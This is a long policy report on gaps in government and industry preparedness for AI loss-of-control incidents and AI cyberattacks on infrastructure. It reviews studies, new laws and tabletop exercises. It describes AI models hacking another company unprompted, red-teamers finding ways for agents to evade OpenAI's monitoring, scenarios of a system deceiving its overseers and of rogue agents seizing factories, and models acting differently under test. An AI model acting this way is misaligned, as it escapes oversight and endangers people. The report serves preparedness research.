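Official warnings have given similar periods. In June 2026, security bodies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned leaders about AI-powered attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, which named water treatment plants among the targets, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*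 (2026). Some signatories sell defensive tools and so gain from alarm, but the intelligence agencies do not, and AI-assisted attacks did increase that autumn. If the warnings are right, a utility that needs 24 months to train its staff will not finish in time.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the buffer to let defenders find software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit such flaws without human help, so the company withheld it from general use and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

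After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install the patch. If AI speeds up the search but not the other steps, the number of known but unpatched flaws grows.

Suppose, again for illustration, that AI agents find 50 flaws a month in the authority's control software and the supplier can repair 20. After a six-month buffer, the agents have found 300 flaws and the supplier has repaired 120, leaving 180 unrepaired. Doubling the speed of the search would raise that to 480, while doubling the speed of repair would cut it to 60. The supplier would do better to spend its next dollar on engineers who write and test repairs, or on AI tools that help them, than on another search.

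The supplier can reduce the danger by first fixing the flaws that would let an attacker stop a pump. AI may also speed up the repairs. In their August letter, the companies wrote that AI is already giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). That probably holds for writing code, but AI does much less to speed up installation at a working plant. For each of the 40 controller updates, the authority has to test the new version on a spare controller, choose an hour when demand is low, and have someone on site who can run the pump by hand if the update fails.

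Publishing a repair also makes it urgent to install, because attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, and an AI system can help them do this quickly. Every site that has not yet installed the update is then easier to attack than it was before. If the authority updates two sites a week, the last will wait 20 weeks, which is most of the six-month buffer.

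## What analyses of advanced AI have found missing

A government preparing for an AI system that escapes control has much less to measure than the water authority, which can count its operators and time them in a drill. Researchers who study this kind of preparedness have therefore worked mostly from documents, hypothetical crises and their own judgement. Four of their studies, published between 2024 and March 2026, largely agree about what is missing. Since then, a real incident and a series of new laws, orders and agreements have tested some of their findings.

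### Three invented emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US federal government could detect and respond to a sudden national security threat from AI. For each of three threats, the paper describes a scenario, lists how officials might learn of the threat and respond, and looks for weak points.

In the loss-of-control story, an AI company's newest system speeds up the company's research tenfold, and tests suggest that the system may soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team asks for a slowdown. The company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. A few employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact.

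In the theft scenario, a foreign state steals the trained parameters of a similar system, probably with an insider's help, and uses them before anyone has worked out how to control the system. In the biological scenario, a company publishes the parameters of a model whose safeguards have passed its tests, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around them. Nobody can recall the copies, so Wasil and colleagues want the government to focus mostly on prevention in both cases. For loss of control, they also outline a response in which officials would, within 48 hours, halt work on the system, secure its parameters and bring together experts in AI and national security.

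The study found weak points at every stage. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, but not anything alarming they noticed outside those tests. An official who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why software that speeds up AI research is a security problem. The government also had no plans for specific AI emergencies. The study's ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors stationed inside the companies, written plans with agreed triggers, and drills.

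Wasil and colleagues call their scenarios illustrative and aim only for plausibility. A weakness of this method is that its findings can reflect assumptions written into the scenarios. The employees in the loss-of-control scenario don't know whom to contact because the scenario was written that way, and nobody checked by asking real employees or calling a real hotline. The finding about what Biden's order left out is firmer, since anyone could check it against the text. That gap soon became wider than the study had described, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

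### Who would notice

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies have no common framework for loss of control. They also have not agreed on which future capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs to watch for, and these gaps make detection harder. Detection depends mainly on developers testing their own models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with few outside checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

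Two agencies that define loss of control differently could disagree about whether to activate an emergency plan. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had, on their own, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An official could argue that the incident met this definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The incident probably did not meet that definition, since OpenAI could still stop its models.

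The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reviewed the federal government's position four months after RAND did. Its report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), calls for three capacities: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. On awareness, CNAS finds that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise, and it expects voluntary sharing to become less reliable as openness puts them at a greater disadvantage. It recommends more money and authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, as well as protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory sharing in case voluntary sharing fails.

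The government has since gained some access. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare. It is hard to judge how well this works because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, The Information reported. Early access also helps only with models that a company intends to release. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the model mainly responsible in July was an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

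Outside evaluators may come closer to filling that gap. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

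These arrangements resemble the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed, but the evaluators work for outside organisations and are there because the companies agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator. Staff who provide access can also get into trouble. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said that the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Whether or not that is true, employees elsewhere may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

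Outside testers have produced firmer evidence than a review of documents could. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by METR in October, describes how two researchers spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

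### From a warning to a decision

In the July incident, both detection and response failed. Otto reports that a monitoring tool flagged the models' activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the work continue until a service failed on 4 July. The water authority's experts disagreed most about whether a duty manager would give the order in time, and a similar step took OpenAI a week.

Somani and colleagues had identified this weakness a year earlier, finding that companies' safety policies were inconsistent on escalation and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff must receive an alert within 30 minutes after a problem is detected, and that work pauses automatically if the problem remains unresolved. This is one of the few escalation standards in the field that include a number, but the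 number applies only to the alert.

The US government does have a scale for cyber incidents in general. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes six levels in the draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The levels depend on the consequences of an incident. AI agents that broke into one company before someone stopped them might therefore rate as green or yellow, even if they could have done far more damage with another day. An escalation threshold for AI probably has to depend on what the system can do and whether anyone can stop it, as well as on the harm so far.

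California's reporting threshold has the same weakness. The state's advanced AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report certain incidents. State officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The month after the disclosure, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

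### Reporting an incident and responding to it

Several governments now require or encourage AI developers to report serious incidents, which is progress on detection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reporting deadlines.

| Rule | Type of incident | Time allowed for the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
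| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law.

The water authority's tanks run dry after 12 hours, so a developer could meet all of these deadlines and still report too late to help. The report would also go to a government office, where someone would have to work out which utilities were at risk and contact them. A reporting law gives the government information, but to act on it the government also needs people on duty, the authority to give orders, and working contacts with the companies and utilities involved.

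SB 53 was designed mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, explains that the law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose their methods, while public bodies check the claims. Open questions include how officials should triage incident reports. The approach also depends on companies making the disclosures they promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

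Most of the official reaction to the July incident came through the law. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards. He filed a lawsuit in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Duball reports that OpenAI had sent notices about its models' behaviour to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. The lawsuit may make companies more careful, and the notices may help the recipients repair any damage, but neither would stop an incident in progress.

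On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to the Lawfare analysis, OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request, and together these actions amounted to a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government can therefore take a company's model off the market within days, but this power would be of little use against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it does not clearly cover a model that a company runs only for its own research.

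### When prevention fails

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that tie precautions to the results of tests on their models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely cover how a company would coordinate a response with rivals, cloud providers, utilities and governments if prevention failed.

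Even very good prevention leaves some need for preparedness. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 cases is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Part of the difficulty is economic. A company that slows its work or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to leave the job to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must together invest enough to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay, even if they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

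Public health and nuclear safety have tools for this problem. International health rules oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for grading nuclear incidents, so people don't have to agree on definitions during one. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for conflicts and omissions. For example, if the water authority expected the AI company to shut down a model within an hour, but the company's plan allowed two days, the public authority could notice the conflict before an attack.

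The paper compares policies and draws on research from other fields, but does not test the registry. A company might file a vague plan to protect itself from lawsuits, or an impressive one that it could not carry out. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own triggers were met, though this would give companies a reason to choose triggers that are hard to reach.

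Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at leading AI companies are preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack, and that many people in the industry expect a major one within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams run preparedness exercises but said that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Much of the industry's planning concerns the political reaction and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which would do little to maintain essential services such as water. Hengesbaugh (2026), a data-security lawyer, writes in the opinion article *Thought for the week* that few ordinary businesses have updated their crisis plans to cover AI incidents.

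### China and Britain

China has gone further than most countries in writing AI into its emergency plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as needing monitoring and prevention. Guidelines issued that September cover how providers of generative AI should prepare for, watch for, respond to and recover from incidents. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so on paper China has some of the escalation structure that Somani and colleagues found missing.

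Zhang and colleagues reviewed these plans along with China's laws and technical standards. They conclude that much of the technical work remains to be done, and that current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They mainly recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to precautions at set thresholds. These measures would cover prevention and early warning, and the researchers compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The study therefore offers little evidence about how well China would respond once an emergency had begun.

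Britain has well-regarded research on AI risks but few dedicated emergency arrangements. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 National Risk Register classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge, and that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss of control. When asked in March what mechanisms coordinate the government's preparedness for loss of control, another minister, Narayan (2026), began the answer in *Artificial Intelligence* with the AI Security Institute's research. An official statement on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page opens the same way, then mentions a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research and a commitment to legislate where there is evidence of serious gaps. None of these measures establishes who would take charge in an emergency, though the research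 may prevent one.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that an AI bill should let the government obtain information from AI companies in a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The bill should also make companies report serious incidents. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views ahead of a review of the nearest existing law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is the national framework for crisis response. After the summer's attacks, GlobalCapital's opinion article *The UK needs better AI governance* complained that no regulatory framework for AI was in sight.

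Many of the AI models used in Britain belong to American companies, so British ministers face a difficulty that American and Chinese ministers mostly avoid. A British law could stop those companies from serving British customers, but it might not apply to a model running on a server in Texas.

### The findings compared

| Gap | Who found it | Evidence used | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
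| Government may learn too late of a danger inside a company | Wasil and colleagues; CNAS | Invented scenarios, reporting rules, federal policy | Narrower: early access to models before release, and outside evaluators at two companies. Internal models remain the weak point |
| No shared definition or warning signs for loss of control | Somani and colleagues | Research on AI risks, company policies | Open |
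| No clear threshold for declaring an emergency | Somani and colleagues | Company policies | Open for governments. OpenAI has a 30-minute rule for internal alerts |
| Weak links between the agencies and companies that would respond | CNAS | Review of federal policy | Little public evidence of readiness. Export controls have worked against released models |
| No means of coordinating when prevention fails | Mengesha | Company policies, comparison with other industries | Open; the registry is a proposal |
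| China's plans lack technical detail for catastrophes | Zhang and colleagues | Laws, plans and standards | Guidelines exist, but their effect in a catastrophe is unproven |
| Britain lacks emergency powers designed for AI | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Policy analysis, lessons from COVID-19 | Open; a review of general emergency law is coming |

Most of the improvement is in detection, where companies could agree to new arrangements without giving up control of their products. The gaps in escalation and coordination have narrowed less. Closing them would require organisations to commit in advance to acting on someone else's warning.

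### Why nobody can say how large the gaps are

Documents can show that a government has no plan for an AI emergency, but not how badly it would respond without one, since capable officials might improvise well. Exercises such as RAND's, in which officials play through a crisis, give some evidence of how well they would respond, but the four studies rely mainly on argument.

Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who share a framework and read the same papers are likely to find the same gaps. Somani and colleagues divide the problem into almost the same stages as Wasil and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher builds on the RAND report.

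Few of the recommendations include a target. For example, CNAS calls for "regular tabletop exercises", which an agency could satisfy with one easy exercise a year. The 48-hour period in the loss-of-control story is more specific, but it raises the same question that the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked about their 72-hour standard. If a dangerous system could copy itself elsewhere in an afternoon, 48 hours would be far too long.

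A measurable version can be simple. Suppose, for illustration, that a government wanted an AI company to be able to call at any time of day and reach an official with the power to act, and to do so within one hour on nine attempts out of ten. An auditor could place ten unannounced calls over three months. If four reached such an official in time, the result would be five calls short of the target. The failed calls would show whether the problem was an outdated phone number, no one on duty or an official who didn't know what to do. The test would cost very little, and it would also have shown whether Wasil and colleagues' worry about a confused official was justified.

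### The case against new emergency machinery

Some critics doubt that governments need much of this yet. A House of Lords Library briefing notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that a Lords committee warned earlier against missing the benefits of AI out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks". The July incident makes such doubts harder to maintain about AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI system that nobody can stop.

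Acting early can also entrench the wrong rules. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which hasty policies may prove ineffective and hard to remove, while delay leaves people exposed. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, so setting a threshold too low might make officials less willing to act when it matters.

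Drastic emergency measures could themselves do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher favours planning for them but warns that shutting down digital networks or power to contain an AI system could break supply chains and cut off life-support equipment. Some proposed powers may not work. Curi reports bipartisan support in Congress for requiring a "kill switch" on advanced AI, but says experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

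A government that can withdraw a model in an emergency can also misuse that power to punish a company or pressure an ally. In July 2026 a committee of British MPs warned that the country's scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", and Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) cited recent American restrictions as an example.

These objections apply mainly to new powers, and much less to a shared definition, a staffed telephone line or a drill, which compel nobody and would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack. CNAS, which opposes burdensome regulation, argues that preparation can protect the AI industry, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades. A government without an emergency law for AI may also use a law meant for something else. In June 2026, American officials used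 export controls, which are meant to govern foreign trade, to take models off the market. A narrow power with clear conditions and an expiry date might have restrained them more.

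## What analyses of cyber-physical systems have found missing

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could still stop them by switching them off. If similar agents were inside a water plant's controllers, switching off the controllers might also stop the water. Analysts of power grids, ports, vehicles and water plants have therefore looked mainly at the machinery and at the people who would have to run it without computers.

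### Why machinery is harder to protect than data

An attack on a cyber-physical system can injure people and break equipment that takes a long time to replace. A utility that loses a large transformer may have to wait for someone to build another, whereas a company can often restore a lost database from a copy within hours. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US President's council of science advisers, describes the winter of 2021, when extreme cold left more than 4.5 million homes in Texas without power. A later study found that the grid had come close to a chain of failures that would have damaged equipment and left the power out for weeks or months.

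Engineers designed much of this infrastructure before anyone thought of networking it, then added computers and security piece by piece. Private companies own most of it in the United States, and PCAST judges that they invest too little in protecting it. Their incentive to do so is limited, since a utility pays for its own spare pumps while its customers bear most of the losses from an outage. A government has to ask the companies, some of which are abroad, to find out what is installed or to have it switched off.

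Infrastructure systems also depend on one another. A RAND study of attacks on critical infrastructure concludes that damage to one system will probably harm others. At the water authority, a power cut could stop the electric pumps at sites without generators, even with an operator beside each pump.

When software fails, manual operation may be the only option, and it works only if people understand the whole system. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey. The pipeline still worked, but according to PCAST, its operators shut it down out of fear and because they did not understand how the computers and the pipeline affected each other. Fuel stopped flowing through 5,500 miles of pipe for four days. A planner who asked only whether attackers could reach the pumps would have missed this danger.

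### The "Day After" format

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a table-top exercise about a much larger attack on such systems. The RAND researchers expect the US government to make most of its policy on advanced AI in response to crises, because the effects could be very large but are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. Officials can still prepare for a crisis, and the exercise is meant to show what they would need.

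RAND calls the format "Day After". A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Ten to 16 participants play the senior officials who advise the President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses will be much the same as today except where the scenario changes them.

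The session has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, answers questions and listens as the group debates what to recommend. In the second, the expert returns with later news, usually bad, and the group decides again. The facilitator then asks participants to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done beforehand.

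The short horizon makes the exercise useful for finding gaps, because participants with only a year or so mostly have to manage with what exists. If the crisis were 15 years away, they could assume that someone would have built whatever they needed.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

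In the second turn, set a week later, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through cyber-physical systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and made small changes to the scenario along the way.

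| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks filled 33 of the 50 places, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND invited many of the officials because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so they may have been more willing than most to take a rogue AI seriously. RAND does not mention anyone from a utility or a robot manufacturer, although they would know best what they could shut down.

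Notetakers recorded each discussion. RAND analysts then searched the notes for the issues on which decisions depended, the capacities that participants wanted and the plans, or "playbooks", that someone should write in advance. They included needs that participants had only implied. For example, if someone asked which delivery robots to switch off, the analysts could infer a need for a list of delivery robots. They identified seven issues, seven capacities and five playbooks.

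### What the participants lacked

Participants most wanted to know who had attacked. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so participants in every run called for faster attribution.

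They also looked for no-regret measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Most of the water authority's options are no-regret measures. Its staff would have to run the pumps by hand whether the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal gang or an AI agent, so slow attribution is mainly a problem for people who may have to retaliate or negotiate.

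All four groups wanted to shut down infected or especially vulnerable machines without shutting down everything, but doubted the government could do it. Officials would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including foreign companies. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an attacker who controls a machine's software could disable a switch that relies on it. In two runs, participants worried that building such switches into many products could threaten security and civil rights.

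A switch would also be of limited use without a way to tell which machines were infected. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers control 10,000 of a country's one million connected vehicles. A test catches 95% of the infected vehicles but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag

9,500 + 49,500 = 59,000 vehicles,

of which about 84% would be healthy, and it would miss 500 infected ones. That is far better than stopping all one million, but some of the healthy vehicles might be ambulances.

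Participants also did not know which infrastructure most needed protection. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, whose 16 entries are as broad as energy and health care. Their questions implied a need for an inventory of the cyber-physical systems in use. They also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the country had not thought this through or built the capacity to do it.

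In the second turn, participants made more speculative requests, asking to understand a rogue AI's motives and to have rules for fighting one. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could destroy some of the electronics they were trying to save. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on the role of civilians. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

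### What the exercise showed

The participants' opinions are useful, but RAND did not test any of the capacities they described.

| Gap | What participants said or asked | What the exercise showed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow attribution | They needed to identify the attacker quickly | Their decisions depended on whom they blamed. The scenario withheld the answer, so the exercise did not measure how fast real investigators work |
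| No inventory of deployed systems | Which systems are in use, and which are most at risk? | The participants had no such list. RAND inferred the need from their questions |
| Weak ability to shut down selected systems | The government would do this badly | Participants doubted it could be done. Nobody tried to shut down a real system |
| No response plan | The country had not prepared one | The participants knew of no suitable plan |

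Many participants also thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This conclusion follows largely from RAND's scenario, in which the agents had already spread around the world by the second turn. The scenario was set in late 2025 to early 2026, and no such attack happened in that period.

The finding on attribution is the strongest because it was directly observable in the exercise. In all four runs, people who suspected different attackers wanted to take incompatible actions. The finding on shutdown would be fairly easy to check. Officials could ask ten manufacturers how many of their machines are in the country, have each manufacturer remotely stop one test machine, and time the whole process.

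Smith and colleagues plan a better test of which capacities matter. In later runs, some groups may have better-protected infrastructure or be able to attribute the attack quickly. If groups with fast attribution still disagreed about what to do, fast attribution would look less valuable than participants assumed. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that RAND has also used the format with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

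### Learning from past breakdowns

PCAST reached some of the same conclusions a year earlier by looking at real failures. In January 2023, a fault in the system that sends safety notices to American pilots delayed about 9,000 flights, because pilots could not take off without the notices. PCAST argues that organisations usually respond to such a failure by strengthening the part that broke. People then trust that part more and make other things depend on it, so its next failure does more damage. A second way to deliver the notices would have helped more.

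The report recommends that each sector set minimum levels of service to maintain even when systems fail. For example, no more than 50,000 people should be without a service such as water for more than seven days. If each of the water authority's 40 sites serves 25,000 people, no more than two sites could be out of action for more than a week. But the authority could leave all one million customers without water for six days and still meet the target. It would need several limits, including a much stricter one for the first day.

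PCAST also suggests ten "leading indicators", which measure preparation instead of counting past incidents. The water authority could adapt several of them.

| Indicator | What the authority could measure |
|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | Hours needed to rebuild one site's control system from scratch |
| Loss of the internet | Sites that keep running without a connection |
| Manual operation | Sites that staff can run by hand, and how often they practise |
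| Completeness of the inventory | Share of controllers that appear on a checked list |
| Shared points of failure | Sites that would stop if one supplier's software failed |

PCAST recommends recording when each figure was last measured, because a change of equipment can make the figure obsolete. It also recommends stress tests in which an organisation works without the internet, and others in which it works under manual control, each for at least 24 hours. The water authority would need its full 240 operators for the manual test, but its drill brought in 54.

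Another suggestion is to put more effort into repair. Using average times, the share of time for which a system is available is

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

If a pump controller fails every 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair, it is available 99.0% of the time. Halving either the failure rate or the repair time would raise this to 99.5%. PCAST thinks faster repair is often the better choice in complex systems. The case for faster repair is probably stronger under attack, because the attacker has some control over how often equipment fails, while the authority decides how many spare controllers to keep.

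The breakdowns are real, but much of the rest of PCAST's case is expert judgement. For example, PCAST asserts that America's adversaries understand the country's infrastructure better than Americans collectively do, but it measures neither side's knowledge. To close this gap, it proposes a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, a classified map of infrastructure and its weak points. PCAST prefers voluntary reporting to targets set by regulators. The leaders of its working group came from Microsoft and Google Cloud, which sell technology to infrastructure operators and might be expected to share this preference. But PCAST concedes that regulated sectors have arguably been better defended.

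One recommendation led to a committee that would write a national research plan, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience*, a page from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. NITRD (2024) instructed the committee to submit a final draft by late June 2025. A research plan may be useful, but it doesn't require utilities to buy spare controllers. RAND's participants were also asking for something like the observatory more than a year after PCAST had proposed it, so either it did not yet exist or people who would need it in a crisis did not know about it.

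### Rehearsing attacks on ports and railways

*Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes a much larger exercise that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, held on 10 and 11 June with more than 5,000 participants. In the scenario, attackers disrupted port logistics and ships' navigation, which halted cargo and caused near-collisions. Cross-border trains stopped, and ransomware paralysed ticketing and the transport authorities. The attackers also exposed passengers' data, which activists used to spread disinformation.

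Participants had to analyse the technical attacks and share what they learned with the right people. The exercise was the first EU-wide test of a 2025 plan that sets out who does what in a cyber crisis, according to the European Commission (2026). It also tested the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that governments can call on for help with an incident.

ENISA said it would present the findings in after-action reports. In its report on the previous exercise, held in June 2024 for the energy sector, ENISA found that energy companies reported incidents well to their national authorities. But observers saw no evidence that the companies shared information with similar companies in other countries. A simulated incident at a gas storage site affected two countries, and there was no procedure for activating a joint response. Electricity companies had one under a separate EU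 rule. The missing procedure is a strong finding because anyone can check whether such a procedure exists, and the exercise showed a situation in which people would need it.

Other results from 2024 are weaker evidence. ENISA reports that 92% of players felt the exercise had significantly improved their readiness, but it did not test them again. Among first-time players, 30% had felt prepared or extremely prepared for the exercise, compared with 60% of returning players. Experience may have helped, or better-prepared organisations may be more likely to return. ENISA also found a gap between how prepared players thought they were and how prepared they turned out to be, especially among newcomers. It recommended software to track whether players dealt with the tasks they were sent, so that evaluators could rely less on self-assessment.

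Unlike RAND's groups, the players in Cyber Europe included people who run power networks, and they had to use real procedures. But a larger exercise is harder to repeat. Cyber Europe takes place every two years, so participants who found a capacity missing in June 2026 may not be able to repeat the test until 2028 or later. By then AI could have changed the attacks a great deal.

### Rules that assume a human driver

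Analysts can find some gaps without running an exercise, by reading the existing rules clause by clause and identifying what each one assumes. In 2016 the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, did this for self-driving cars. Its reviewers searched the federal vehicle safety standards for references to a driver, then checked the standards against a range of imagined vehicles, including some with no steering wheel or pedals.

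From reading the standards, the reviewers found few obstacles for automated cars of conventional design but many for vehicles without driver controls. The brake standard, for example, required a foot control even in cars with no human driver. In 2022, six years after the review, regulators closed part of this gap by amending the crash-protection standards to accommodate vehicles without manual controls. In 2025 they announced plans to revise further standards, including those for windscreen wipers and lamps.

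This method takes little work, and anyone can check the result against the text. Its main limit is that the Volpe reviewers looked for rules that would obstruct the new technology, while a preparedness analyst also needs to find protections that would disappear. For example, a police officer can signal to a human driver to pull over, but an empty car needs another way to receive and obey the order. The water authority could search its own manuals for every instruction that begins "the operator checks". For each one, it could ask who would do the checking if software ran the site, and whether that person could still do it if the software failed.

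Reviews of this kind also need to be repeated, because a machine can change after it is sold. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. A safety test done before such an update would be of little use in predicting how the robot behaved afterwards.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

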